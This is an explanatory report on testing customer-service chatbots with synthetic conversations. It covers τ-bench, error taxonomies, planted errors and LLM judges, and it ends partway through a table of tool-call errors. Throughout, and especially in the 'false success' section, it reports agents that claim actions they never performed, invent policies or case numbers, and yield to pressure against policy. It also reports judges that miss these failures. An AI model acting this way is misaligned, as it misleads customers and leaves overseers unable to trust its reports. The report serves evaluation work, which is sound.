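# Synthetic dialogues for testing customer-service chatbots: agent errors, simulated customers and deployment failures

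## What synthetic support conversations are and what they test

A synthetic support conversation is a customer-service dialogue in which no real customer took part. Companies and researchers use these dialogues to test customer-service chatbots, which this report calls agents; people doing the same job are called human representatives. In some dialogues, a person or a language model (the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT) writes both sides and deliberately puts a mistake in the agent's lines. In others, a language model plays a customer with a problem such as a lost parcel or a wrong bill, and the company's actual agent responds to the complaint.

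The mistakes that worry companies can be small and plausible. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

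In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this implied the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers rejected the idea, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

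Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have involved a language model. A case from April 2025 more clearly did. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, describes how users of the coding assistant Cursor were logged out whenever they switched devices. Those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam", a bot, which said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. There was no such policy. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised on Reddit and said the company was looking into a bug.

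The Air Canada and Cursor errors were both wrong facts, but detecting them requires different checks. The Air Canada answer contradicted the airline's own page, so comparing the two would have revealed the error. No Cursor page contradicted the answer about its policy, so a checker would have had to notice that the policy was missing from everything the company had written.

### What an agent consists of

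In a typical current agent, a language model writes the replies. Search software finds passages in FAQs and help pages that seem relevant to the customer's message and adds them to the model's input. The model can also make tool calls, which are requests to outside software, for example to look up or cancel an order. The company writes a policy in ordinary prose that sets out what the agent may do and when it must refuse.

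*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of test tasks built around this design, without the document search. The agent receives the policy as standing instructions, and at every turn it either writes to the customer or makes a tool call. Software enforces some of the rules. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the written policy. An airline passenger's free baggage depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, much as it would from a human representative.

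An agent can do harm without writing a false sentence, and the fault may lie outside the language model. In June 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that intruders had taken over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that sends password-reset links. Meta said the tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code let requests through without checking the requester's email address against the one on file. SecurityWeek reported that Meta counted 20,225 people as potentially affected and said the true number could be smaller. A tester who read only the agent's replies would probably have seen nothing wrong.

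### Why scripts and live trials leave gaps

The obvious way to test an agent is to ask it questions with known answers, but a list of questions covers only the cases its writer imagined. "Can I get the bereavement rate after my trip?" would have exposed Air Canada's error. Few writers would have imagined the case described in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026). The toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, but when the customer wrote back to question the increase, the company's agent confirmed it. To script that case, a tester would have had to suppose that the company's own email was wrong.

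Scripts also stop working after the agent's first reply, because the customer's next message depends on whether the agent asked for an order number, offered a credit or misunderstood the question. Recorded conversations have the same problem because, as Yao and colleagues note, they test an agent only along paths that somebody has already collected.

Live trials do not have this problem, since people respond to whatever the agent does, but they are slow. *Large-Scale Chatbot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (Iglesias, Batra and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the British bank NatWest, argues that small human trials and manual review cannot keep up with developers who keep rewriting an agent's instructions. Each rewrite may break something that worked before, so each one needs another round of testing.

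Small trials also miss rare errors. If an agent gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 500, a trial of 100 conversations has about an 82% chance of including no such answer. And if the trial uses real customers, they suffer the consequences of any errors.

Much of the appeal of simulation is that it costs less than using people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to work through τ-bench tasks with an agent, and expected four conversations to take 35 to 40 minutes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents for a simulated retail conversation, covering both the agent and the customer. At these rates, running all 115 retail tasks eight times would take people about 140 hours, or cost about $560 with simulated customers. However, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers often give different test results than people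 do.

### Planted errors and elicited errors

The two kinds of synthetic conversation test different things. In an invented example, a shop refunds returns within 30 days of delivery and gives store credit up to day 60. On day 41, a customer asks for her money back on a kettle. The right reply is to offer her store credit.

In a conversation with a planted error, the test's author writes the whole exchange. The author has the agent say that the refund window is 45 days and that the money will be on the customer's card by Friday, then records where the error is (the agent's first turn) and what kind it is (a wrong fact). Other kinds include a missing action or a breach of policy. The finished text goes to a checker, which may be an LLM judge (a language model that scores conversations or marks their errors), a program that monitors live traffic, or a human reviewer. The shop's agent never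 ran, so the test measures only whether the checker flags that turn. The author also needs control conversations, in which the agent correctly offers store credit, because otherwise a checker that flagged every conversation would get a perfect score.

A simulated customer is a language model that improvises its side of the dialogue from a short instruction, such as: "Your kettle arrived 41 days ago. You want a refund and don't know the shop's rules. You are impatient, but you will take store credit if the agent holds firm." The shop's real agent replies using its usual policy and tools, so neither side is scripted. The agent may offer credit immediately, or it may hold out through two complaints and issue the refund after the third. Giving in like this is an elicited error, meaning one the agent made by itself, and it may not recur when the same instruction is run again.

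Testers know where a planted error is, but it may not resemble the mistakes that agents really make. Elicited errors are real mistakes, but a person or a program has to find them. At NatWest, Iglesias and colleagues use an LLM judge to score simulated conversations for qualities such as factual accuracy, compliance and empathy, alongside testing by human experts. They report strong agreement between the judge and the experts on the objective measures, but they give no figure and don't claim the same for the subjective ones.

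A judge's errors can badly distort estimates of how often an agent fails. Suppose the agent makes an error in 10 conversations out of 100, and the judge catches 8 of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 12.5 conversations on average, and more than a third of the flags will be false. A developer who saw only the total would overestimate the agent's error rate and still not know about two of the real failures. Developers can use planted errors to measure how many failures the judge catches, and control conversations to measure how often it flags sound ones.

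### From early simulators to τ-bench

Simulated customers are older than language models. Iglesias and colleagues trace them back to PARADISE, a 1997 framework by Marilyn Walker and colleagues for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, and to the agenda-based simulators that Jost Schatzmann and colleagues described in 2007. PARADISE was more a scoring method than a simulator. It related the satisfaction of human users to whether they completed their task and to the demands of the conversation, such as its length. The agenda-based simulator replaced the human user. It held a goal, such as finding a cheap restaurant in the centre of town, and a stack of things still to convey or ask, which it updated after each reply from the system. Its output was symbolic, closer to a filled-in form than to speech, and its designers used it to train dialogue systems that needed more practice than human volunteers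 could supply. Language models removed the need for symbols, because a paragraph of plain English is now enough to set up a simulated customer.

τ-bench is the best-known test of this newer sort. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail half runs on an invented database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can read or change it only through tool calls. Each task includes an instruction that only the simulated customer sees. In one, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

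The simulated customer opens the conversation and improvises from there. It sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ends the conversation by producing a stop marker. The agent has at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. Under the shop's policy a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 both appear in its messages. In the paper's notation the score is

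$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and the second only if the agent gave the customer all the required information. The wording of the conversation can vary as much as it likes.

Checking the database can reveal failures that reading the transcript would miss. Mitchell describes a Facebook user who, in April 2026, pressed Meta's support agent to escalate a problem and received a case number. When the user challenged it, the agent replied that it had made the number up and had created no ticket. The earlier message looks like good service in the transcript, but a database check would show that the ticket is missing.

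Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also miss errors. An agent that returned the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass. The method also works only if each instruction allows exactly one correct outcome, so the team ran trial conversations with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, rewrote any instruction that proved ambiguous, and repeated the process. Of the 40 failed retail conversations they examined by hand, 4 still failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. The agent caused the other 36 failures.

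Because the simulated customer words things differently each time, the same task can pass on one run and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark reports the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 runs out of 8 has a success rate of 75% on that task, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 experiments and long since overtaken, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all of eight. Had every task been equally hard for it, eight successes in a row would have come up only about 2% of the time. The agent must have handled some tasks almost every time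 and others almost never, which the average alone would not show.

Yao and colleagues also tested the GPT-4o agent without the written policy. Its success rate fell by 22 percentage points on the airline tasks but by only about 4 on the retail tasks. Common sense was evidently enough for most of the retail tasks this agent could do, so a good retail score was weak evidence that it had used the policy.

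Later benchmarks extend this basic setup. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench as adding a telecom setting in which the customer can also make tool calls, as in technical support when customers have to change a setting on their own device. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an agent that has tools and policies, and extends the tasks to requests that involve several kinds of service.

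## The kinds of error a support agent makes

τ-bench gives each conversation a pass or a fail. To repair an agent, a developer also needs to know what went wrong, and anyone who plants errors in a conversation must first decide what an error is. Researchers have published many lists of error categories, which overlap, disagree and leave things out.

### What counts as an agent error

An agent error is something the agent writes, does or fails to do that breaks the company's policy, conflicts with its records, or deprives the customer of help or information that the policy allows. Whether something is an error depends on what the agent knew or could have looked up at the time. Suppose the customer with the 41-day-old kettle says that it arrived three weeks ago. Offering her a refund is an error if the delivery date is in the order record and the agent didn't look, but not if the shop keeps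 no delivery dates.

*CoPrUS* (Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of customer mistake. A customer may fail to understand a message and immediately ask about it, or misunderstand it and carry on until something later doesn't fit. In the third, milder kind, the customer asks a question only loosely related to the task. None of these is an agent error, but the agent's next reply may be one if it doesn't clear up the confusion.

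A correct refusal is not an error either, even if it annoys the customer. An agent that gives in and refunds the kettle on day 41 has made an error, though the customer will probably rate the agent highly. The agent is also not at fault for a bad policy. If 30 days is a stingy limit, the company should change it, and a tester who logged every refusal as an agent error would send the developers to fix the agent instead of the policy. The typo was the toilet-paper company's mistake, and its agent made an error in confirming it only if the agent could have looked up the right number of rolls.

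Some errors are harder to identify because the agent's reply is true. On day 41 the customer asks whether she will get her money back, and the agent replies that refunds reach the card within five working days. That is true of every refund the shop makes, but she won't be getting one. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to say enough, tell the truth, keep to the point and be clear. The agent's reply says too little, and the customer will conclude that she is getting a refund. The reply is an error because the policy allowed the agent to tell her that she could have only store credit. A checker that compared each sentence with the shop's help pages would find nothing wrong.

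A claim can also be an error because the agent had no grounds for it. This applies even if the claim happens to be true, since an agent that guesses will eventually guess wrong. *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (2023) describes a system that told a user about pet-friendliness when it had no means of checking it, and counts this as false information.

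An agent may issue a refund that is due, in the right amount and to the right card, but skip the identity check that the policy requires. τ-bench would pass the run, but skipping the check is still an error, because the agent would have done the same for a thief. Such cases may be common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that Cao, Driouich and Thomas found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. They used LLM judges for part of this work, so some of the breaches may be false alarms.

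A conversation can succeed despite the agent's errors. In *AuGPT* (2021), expert annotators read 130 of a dialogue system's conversations and found at least one error in 50. Only 17 conversations failed, so the system recovered in at least 33 of the 50. Mistakes in the system's running record of what the user wanted came up 30 times and accounted for 10 failed conversations, while wrong choices about what to do next came up 21 times and accounted for 2. Counting only failed conversations would therefore miss most of the errors, though an error count alone would make the agent look worse than its customers find it.

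### Sorting by conversational norm

One way to sort errors is by the rule of conversation they break. *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) builds such a list from two earlier ones. The older list was theoretical. It combined Grice's four maxims of conversation with four scopes: the single utterance, the reply, the whole conversation and the world outside it. After some removals and additions, it had 16 error types. Annotators could not apply it consistently, perhaps because chatbots make errors that a theory of human conversation wouldn't cover. For the other list, researchers wrote more than 1,500 comments on chatbots' errors, and a clustering program sorted the comments into 17 groups. Annotators agreed with each other more often when using this list, but it reflected the errors chatbots made at the time.

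The combined list also has 17 types. It keeps the four scopes and divides each into errors of form and errors of content. Errors of form are usually obvious. For example, a chatbot asked "What do you eat?" answers "I like sports." A reply with the right form can still lack the expected content, as when a chatbot asked if it has favourite sweets answers only "Yes". Across a whole conversation, an unexplained change of topic is an error of form, while repetition and self-contradiction are errors of content.

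To test the lists, two experts in language annotation and ten crowd workers labelled 599 chatbot utterances that at least half of 30 earlier readers had marked as actual or possible breakdowns. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The experts reached 0.567 with the combined list, 0.362 with the data-based list and 0.186 with the theoretical one. The crowd workers reached 0.488, 0.427 and 0.206. Even with the combined list, the experts often put the same utterance under different headings.

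The chatbots in this work made small talk in Japanese, and the list fits customer service badly. Its only category for false facts, "wrong information", covers statements so clearly wrong that they are hard to interpret, such as the claim that Bob Dylan was a member of the Beatles. The Air Canada chatbot's answer about bereavement fares did harm because it was easy to interpret and plausible. The list also has no category for a wrong refund or a booking that never went through, since small talk involves neither.

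Many of the same category names recur in FEDI, a dataset of 8,852 service dialogues from *Learning from Implicit User Feedback, Emotions and Demographic Information* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2024). The dialogues concern posting parcels, topping up prepaid SIM cards, registering visitors at an office and answering questions about insurance and finance. GPT-3.5 wrote all but 326 of them, most with planted errors. The error types come from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues), which examined six existing dialogue datasets. *FEDI v2 Dataset* (Bez, Petrak and colleagues, 2025) improves the dialogues and adds a task and more subject areas.

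FEDI uses nine error types, including three ways of ignoring the customer (ignoring a question, a request or an expectation), factual errors, unexplained changes of topic, and rudeness. The "Attribute Error" type, which suits service work in particular, is a failure to pick up a detail that the task needs, such as the destination of a parcel. In one of the dialogues, a customer asks whether her insurance covers flood damage at home, and the agent replies with a rule about disability and deductibles. The dataset labels this as a change of topic. In another, the agent ignores an expectation by recommending a box for an express parcel without saying how long delivery will take, so the customer has to ask.

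FEDI also records how the customer reacts to an error. Customers usually correct a factual error, but when the agent ignores a question or an expectation, they most often carry on with the conversation. GPT-3.5 generated these reactions, so they are weak evidence about real people. But if real customers behave the same way, a company that looks for errors by counting complaints will catch factual errors and miss unanswered questions.

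FEDI is much closer to customer service than a list of errors for small talk, but its labels still apply to messages. They can miss the error when an agent promises a SIM top-up and never performs it, because the message itself may be good.

### Sorting by action

In tests like τ-bench, the tester knows which records a task requires the agent to change, and how, and which facts the agent must tell the customer. Comparing these requirements with what the agent did gives four categories of error.

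- A wrong argument is a call to the right tool with a wrong detail. The kettle cost £31, and the agent issues store credit for £13.
- A missing action is a required tool call that the agent never makes, such as the one that issues the credit.
- An extra action is a tool call that changes something the task should have left alone. The agent issues the credit and also cancels the customer's order for a toaster.
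- A wrong output is a failure to tell the customer a required fact, or to tell it correctly. The agent issues the credit and says that it lasts for two years, when it lasts for one.

In τ-bench's formula, any of the first three errors normally sets $r_{\text{action}}$ to 0, though a needless lookup doesn't affect the score because it changes no records. A wrong output sets $r_{\text{output}}$ to 0 only if a required figure is missing. The check doesn't detect false statements that accompany the right figures, so an agent that quoted Mei Davis both amounts and then promised her a discount that doesn't exist would pass.

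These categories require much less judgement than a phrase like "unclear intention", but testers still need a rule for matching the agent's tool calls to the required ones. Suppose the agent credits the right amount to the wrong order. One tester may record a single wrong argument, and another may record a missing action (no credit on the right order) plus an extra action (a credit on the wrong one). Two teams could therefore report different mixes of errors from the same logs. If the agent uses the wrong tool, such as refunding the kettle instead of issuing credit, most testers would probably record a missing action and an extra one. There are also finer schemes, such as the eight tool errors of ToolCritic, a checker for tool use.

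The larger limitation is that somebody has to work out the correct actions beforehand. That is feasible for a benchmark's invented tasks, but nobody does it for live customers. The comparison also ignores tone. If it covers only the final records, it ignores the order of actions too, so an agent that issued a refund before checking the customer's identity would get full marks.

### Sorting by reading bad conversations

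Other researchers start from conversations that went badly and look for patterns. For *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, each author separately read ten dialogues from a study with real users and proposed error categories. Their categories include self-contradiction, repetition, poor fluency and false information, and they report that repetition often annoyed people into quitting. The mix of errors depended on the users' goals. Self-contradiction was 1.6 percentage points more common when users had open goals than when they had closed ones.

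*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 100 lowest-scoring dialogues from its tests of a customer-service chatbot. GPT-5 named up to two causes for each low score, the researchers grouped similar causes, and a doctoral student checked and refined the groups. The largest group was identification failure (44%), in which the chatbot missed a key fact, a date or the point of the customer's question. In the other groups, the chatbot pursued its own aims and neglected the customer's (goal inflexibility, 25%), asked again after the customer had refused (repetitive questioning, 17%) or handled changes of subject badly (inadequate steering, 14%). These are probably shares of causes rather than of dialogues, because they add up to 100% even though a dialogue could have two causes.

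These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary support agents because this chatbot had an unusual job. It answered questions about finance and also chose when to ask customers for information that the company wanted. In one conversation printed in the paper, the customer asks how much of a firm's operating cash was retained in 2013. The chatbot answers, then asks what total amount the firm could deduct from its future income tax because of amortisation. The customer declines to say and asks about signs of financial stability. The chatbot answers and repeats its question. An agent that only answers questions has fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

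The score also shaped the result. The researchers call it user satisfaction, but no customer gave it. It is

$$\text{score} = \frac{C + 5(1 - R)}{2}$$

where $C$ is a rating from 1 to 5 of how naturally the chatbot's questions fit into the conversation, and $R$ is the share of those questions that the customer refused or ignored. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the chatbot's answers were correct. A chatbot that smoothly gave out false figures could get a perfect score, and its conversations would never reach the bottom 100. Researchers who group bad conversations can find only the errors that their measure of badness picks up.

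The table applies the main categories from all three approaches to the kettle shop. The last column lists the minimum a checker would need to see to notice each error.

| Error category | Sorted by | Invented example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored question | Norm | Asked when the credit expires, the agent says that kettles are popular this month. | Transcript |
| Ignored expectation | Norm | Asked "Can you tell me my balance?", the agent replies "Yes." | Transcript |
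| Self-contradiction | Norm | The agent offers credit, then says that the order is too old for credit. | Transcript |
| Rudeness | Norm | The agent says that a careful person would have read the returns page. | Transcript |
| Factual error | Norm | The agent says that the refund window is 45 days. | Company knowledge |
| Attribute error | Norm | The customer says 41 days, and the agent proceeds as if she had said 14. | Transcript |
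| Wrong argument | Action | The agent issues credit for £13 instead of £31. | Tool calls |
| Missing action | Action | The agent promises the credit and never issues it. | Tool calls |
| Extra action | Action | The agent also cancels the toaster. | Tool calls |
| Wrong output | Action | The agent says that the credit lasts two years instead of one. | Company knowledge |
| Identification failure | Reading | The customer asks about the kettle she returned, and the agent discusses the one she kept. | Transcript |
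| Goal inflexibility | Reading | The agent presses for a review of the website while she asks about her credit. | Transcript |
| Repetitive questioning | Reading | The agent asks for her phone number again after she has refused to give it. | Transcript |
| Inadequate steering | Reading | She turns to a broken lid, and the agent jumps back to its survey without answering. | Transcript |

One error can fit several rows. An agent that mishears 41 as 14 has made what FEDI calls an attribute error and Huang and colleagues call an identification failure. If it then enters the wrong date in a form, it has also made a wrong-argument error. Rates from different lists can't be added or compared.

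### Claims of success after a failure

Some errors belong to two categories, and the combination is worse than either error alone. If the agent fails to issue a credit but tells the customer that it has, the customer will wait for the credit instead of asking again. The Facebook user who received an invented case number was in this position until they challenged it.

Advani calls this false success and measured how often it happens in 9,876 finished runs of simulated customer service from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. Eight models played the agent, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since replaced most of them. By the benchmark's own check of the final records, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

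Advani then sorted the failures by matching the agent's last message against two sets of text patterns. The first set covered claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "your refund has been processed". The second covered admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human agent". A failed run counted as a false success if the message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

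| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. False success occurred in about 10% of all runs in airline and retail combined, and in 0.4% in telecom.

Sorting by wording is crude because the patterns accept "has been" anywhere in the last message, so "it has been a pleasure" would count as a claim of success. This can't have happened often, because a human reader who checked 100 of the supposed false successes confirmed 92. Tasks with several parts raise a more serious doubt. An agent that correctly cancels one order, mishandles the exchange of another and truthfully reports the cancellation would fail the task and count as a false success. None of the disagreements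 Advani describes was of this kind. Either such cases are rare, or the reader was judging how the conversation ended rather than whether each claim was true.

The rate of false success claims varied more between models than between the airline and retail domains. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Anthropic models in roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies. In Advani's reading of these runs, that reasoning included arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

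Telecom may have been so different because its customers have tools too and can check, for example, whether a phone has a connection. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the records. If a telecom agent wrongly says the problem is solved, the customer can see this and object, and the conversation continues. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since τ²-bench has one domain of this type and just 15 false successes in it. Telecom also differs from the other domains in that its runs failed half as often (11% against 22%) and its tasks involve troubleshooting more than refunds.

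The text patterns might also have undercounted false successes in telecom, because many of the patterns concern refunds, bookings and cancellations, and "your data should work now" matches none of them. Messages that match neither set of patterns count as ambiguous, but even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to about 21%, less than half the airline figure. The gap is therefore probably real, whatever its cause. If the hypothesis is right, simulated customers who can check the agent's work will produce fewer false successes than those who have to take the agent's word, so testers should give simulated customers the same ability to check as the company's real customers have.

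Advani repeated the measurement without relying on wording. In AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate everyday apps such as email and shopping, some agents end by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent recorded "success". The figure doesn't carry over to customer service, because these are older models doing a different job, but it shows that false success isn't merely a product of the text patterns.

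LLM judges were poor at spotting false successes. Advani gave five judges the τ²-bench conversations, including tool results, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge was scored on how often it found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score was 64%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. The same judge scored 58% with that message included, and 63% when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. The judges also rated honest failures as worse than false successes, so a company that used them to choose between agents might reward the one that misinforms its customers. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

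A much simpler program, which weighs the words and word pairs in a conversation, did better. Advani trained it on runs already labelled as false or real successes, and it scored about 83% on tasks that were not in its training data. If a company had people review one conversation in ten, the program would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags would be false alarms. When moved between airline and retail, the program scored below 70% until it had 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. Both methods work from the text of the conversation, and checking the records directly would be more reliable.

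### Whether a fixed list is enough

Neither the 17 error types for small talk nor the nine in FEDI include false success. A list of errors reflects the systems of its time, as Higashinaka and colleagues said of the list they built from comments. Agents that issue refunds can fail in ways that earlier chatbots could not. One way to update the lists is to let a program propose new categories.

Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, built such a program, called SEEED. It works in four steps.

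1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, summarises the conversation in at most 250 characters, with emphasis on anything wrong in the agent's last message. It doesn't see the list of error types, so that it won't force new errors into old categories.
2. Two smaller networks convert the conversation and the summary into lists of numbers, which a further layer combines into one.
3. A clustering program groups conversations whose numbers are similar. A conversation can belong partly to several groups.
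4. If a group matches no known type, Llama writes a name and a definition for it from sample conversations.

The networks in the second step learn from labelled examples. Training moves conversations with the same error closer together and those with different errors further apart. It focuses on examples that the clustering program put in the wrong group or almost did.

To test SEEED, the researchers withheld some error types during training and measured how often it correctly sorted errors of both known and withheld types. They compared it with GPT-4o, which received definitions of every type but examples of only the known ones. The accuracies on FEDI were as follows.

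| Types withheld | GPT-4o, known | GPT-4o, withheld | SEEED, known | SEEED, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 11% | 41% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% | 17% | 48% | 22% |
| 75% | 15% | 17% | 64% | 26% |

GPT-4o barely beat random guessing, which scored between 10% and 13%. SEEED did better throughout, but it put most errors of withheld types in the wrong group. Its accuracy on known types rises down the table partly because it has fewer types to tell apart. The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven, since SEEED trained on thousands of labelled conversations and GPT-4o saw only a few examples. On withheld types, SEEED beat the best rival clustering method by at most 8 points, and with 25% of FEDI's types withheld, one rival beat it by 3.

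The test was also easier than real use because every conversation ended with an agent error, so SEEED only had to classify the error, not detect whether there was one. A company would need a separate checker to detect errors, tested on control conversations. SEEED also assigns one error type to each message, and the clustering program must be given the total number of types in advance, which nobody can know while some types are still undiscovered.

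Some of the low scores are due to overlap between the labels. GPT-4o and Phi-4, a smaller model in the same test, often labelled an Ignore Expectation error as Ignore Request, and an Ignore Request error as a change of topic. In FEDI, both Ignore labels mean the agent failed to do what the customer wanted. Ignore Expectation applies when the agent falls short of the task description, and Ignore Request when the reply points to a technical limitation of the system. When the kettle shop's agent answers a request for store credit with a remark about delivery times, all three labels are defensible. GPT-4o often included the official label among its top three answers.

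SEEED's own definitions blur the same distinctions. Llama proposed the name "Unaddressed Request" for the withheld type Ignore Question and "Disregarded Request" for Ignore Request. A developer who received both would have trouble saying how they differ. The names were this close even though the researchers supplied only conversations that SEEED had grouped correctly. However, Llama's definition of an attribute error was almost identical to the original.

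In Soda-Eval, another of the datasets, the labels look wrong. Replies that suggest seeing a doctor to someone who feels unwell are often labelled incoherent. GPT-4o and Phi-4 gave reasons for classifying some of these replies as error-free, which lowered their scores. Petrak and colleagues suspect that too few people checked the labels, which a language model helped produce. They do not report how well human readers would do on the same task, so it is hard to tell how far any program could improve.

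A company therefore has reason to keep its list short and to define each category by something a checker can observe. The transcript may not show whether an agent couldn't act or merely didn't. The AuGPT annotators could trace errors to causes because their system had separate components, but an agent that is mostly one language model has fewer parts to inspect. Merging the two FEDI labels would lose a little detail but make the counts more reliable. A short list will miss new kinds of error, and SEEED is not yet accurate enough to find them unaided, so someone still has to read the failures that fit no category.

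## Writing errors into conversations on purpose

A tester who has a list of error categories can write examples of each into conversations and count how many a checker finds. This takes six steps: get a clean conversation, choose a category and a turn, rewrite that turn, deal with the turns that follow, add control conversations, and check the labels. A mistake at any step can make the checker look better or worse than it is.

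### Starting from a clean conversation

In a clean version of the kettle conversation, the customer asks for her money back and the agent asks for her order number. The agent looks up the order, finds that a £31 kettle arrived 41 days ago, explains that this is too late for a refund and offers store credit. She accepts. The agent makes a tool call that issues £31 of credit, receives a confirmation, and tells her that the credit is in her account and lasts a year. She asks for her balance, and the agent looks it up and says it is £31.

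A tester can write such conversations by hand, take them from an existing dataset or have a language model generate them. Generated conversations often contain more errors than they appear to. *ToolWeave* (Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates conversations with tool calls for training agents. The team sampled 200 conversations from this program and 200 from each of two earlier ones, ToolDial and ToolFlow, and counted the accidental errors.

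| Accidental error | ToolWeave | ToolDial | ToolFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up tool name | 0% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Made-up name for a detail in a tool call | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Made-up or wrong value in a tool call | 20% | 4.5% | 46.5% |
| Made-up statement to the customer | 0% | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| No such error | 80% | 46.5% | 16.5% |

A conversation can count in several rows. The ToolFlow figures may understate that program's performance, because Khandelwal and colleagues rebuilt it from its published prompts. ToolWeave probably does better because it plans each conversation before writing it, and the plan records whether the customer or an earlier tool call supplied each value. Even so, one in five of its conversations has a wrong value. In one of these, the customer asks to pay $201.40 and the tool call has 20140. Some payment software counts in cents, so a reader would need the tool's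 definition to be sure this is a mistake.

A tester who generated controls the same way as these training conversations would have the same problem. If 20% of the controls contained an accidental error, a perfect checker would flag those, and the tester would record a false-alarm rate of 20%.

Conversations written by people have errors too. *Improving Dialogue Management Through Data Optimization* (Medina-Ramírez, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera, 2024) discusses errors in two datasets that appear often in this work, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) and MultiWOZ, which has about 10,000 conversations about bookings with people on both sides. To address these errors, the researchers built a generator that creates dialogues from fixed rules and lets its user set the kinds of error and how often each occurs. Its output consists of symbols for intentions and actions, so it suits research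 on how mislabelled data harms dialogue systems but would be no use for testing a checker that reads ordinary sentences.

### Choosing and writing the mistake

Suppose the tester wants the kettle shop's agent to claim an action it never took. The obvious turn to edit is the one in which the agent issues the credit. The tester deletes the tool call and its confirmation but keeps the sentence telling the customer that the credit is in her account. The agent's words don't change, so a checker can't find the error by its style.

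Editing thousands of conversations like this by hand would take too long. In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model do most of the editing. They took conversations from SGD, involving 40 tools in all, and inserted eight kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

| ToolCritic category | The agent's mistake | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool prediction | Calls the wrong tool | Issues a refund instead of credit |
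| Premature invocation | Calls a tool before the customer has given the necessary information | Looks up a made-up order number without asking for hers |
| Required arguments | Gets a required detail wrong | Issues £13 instead of £31 |
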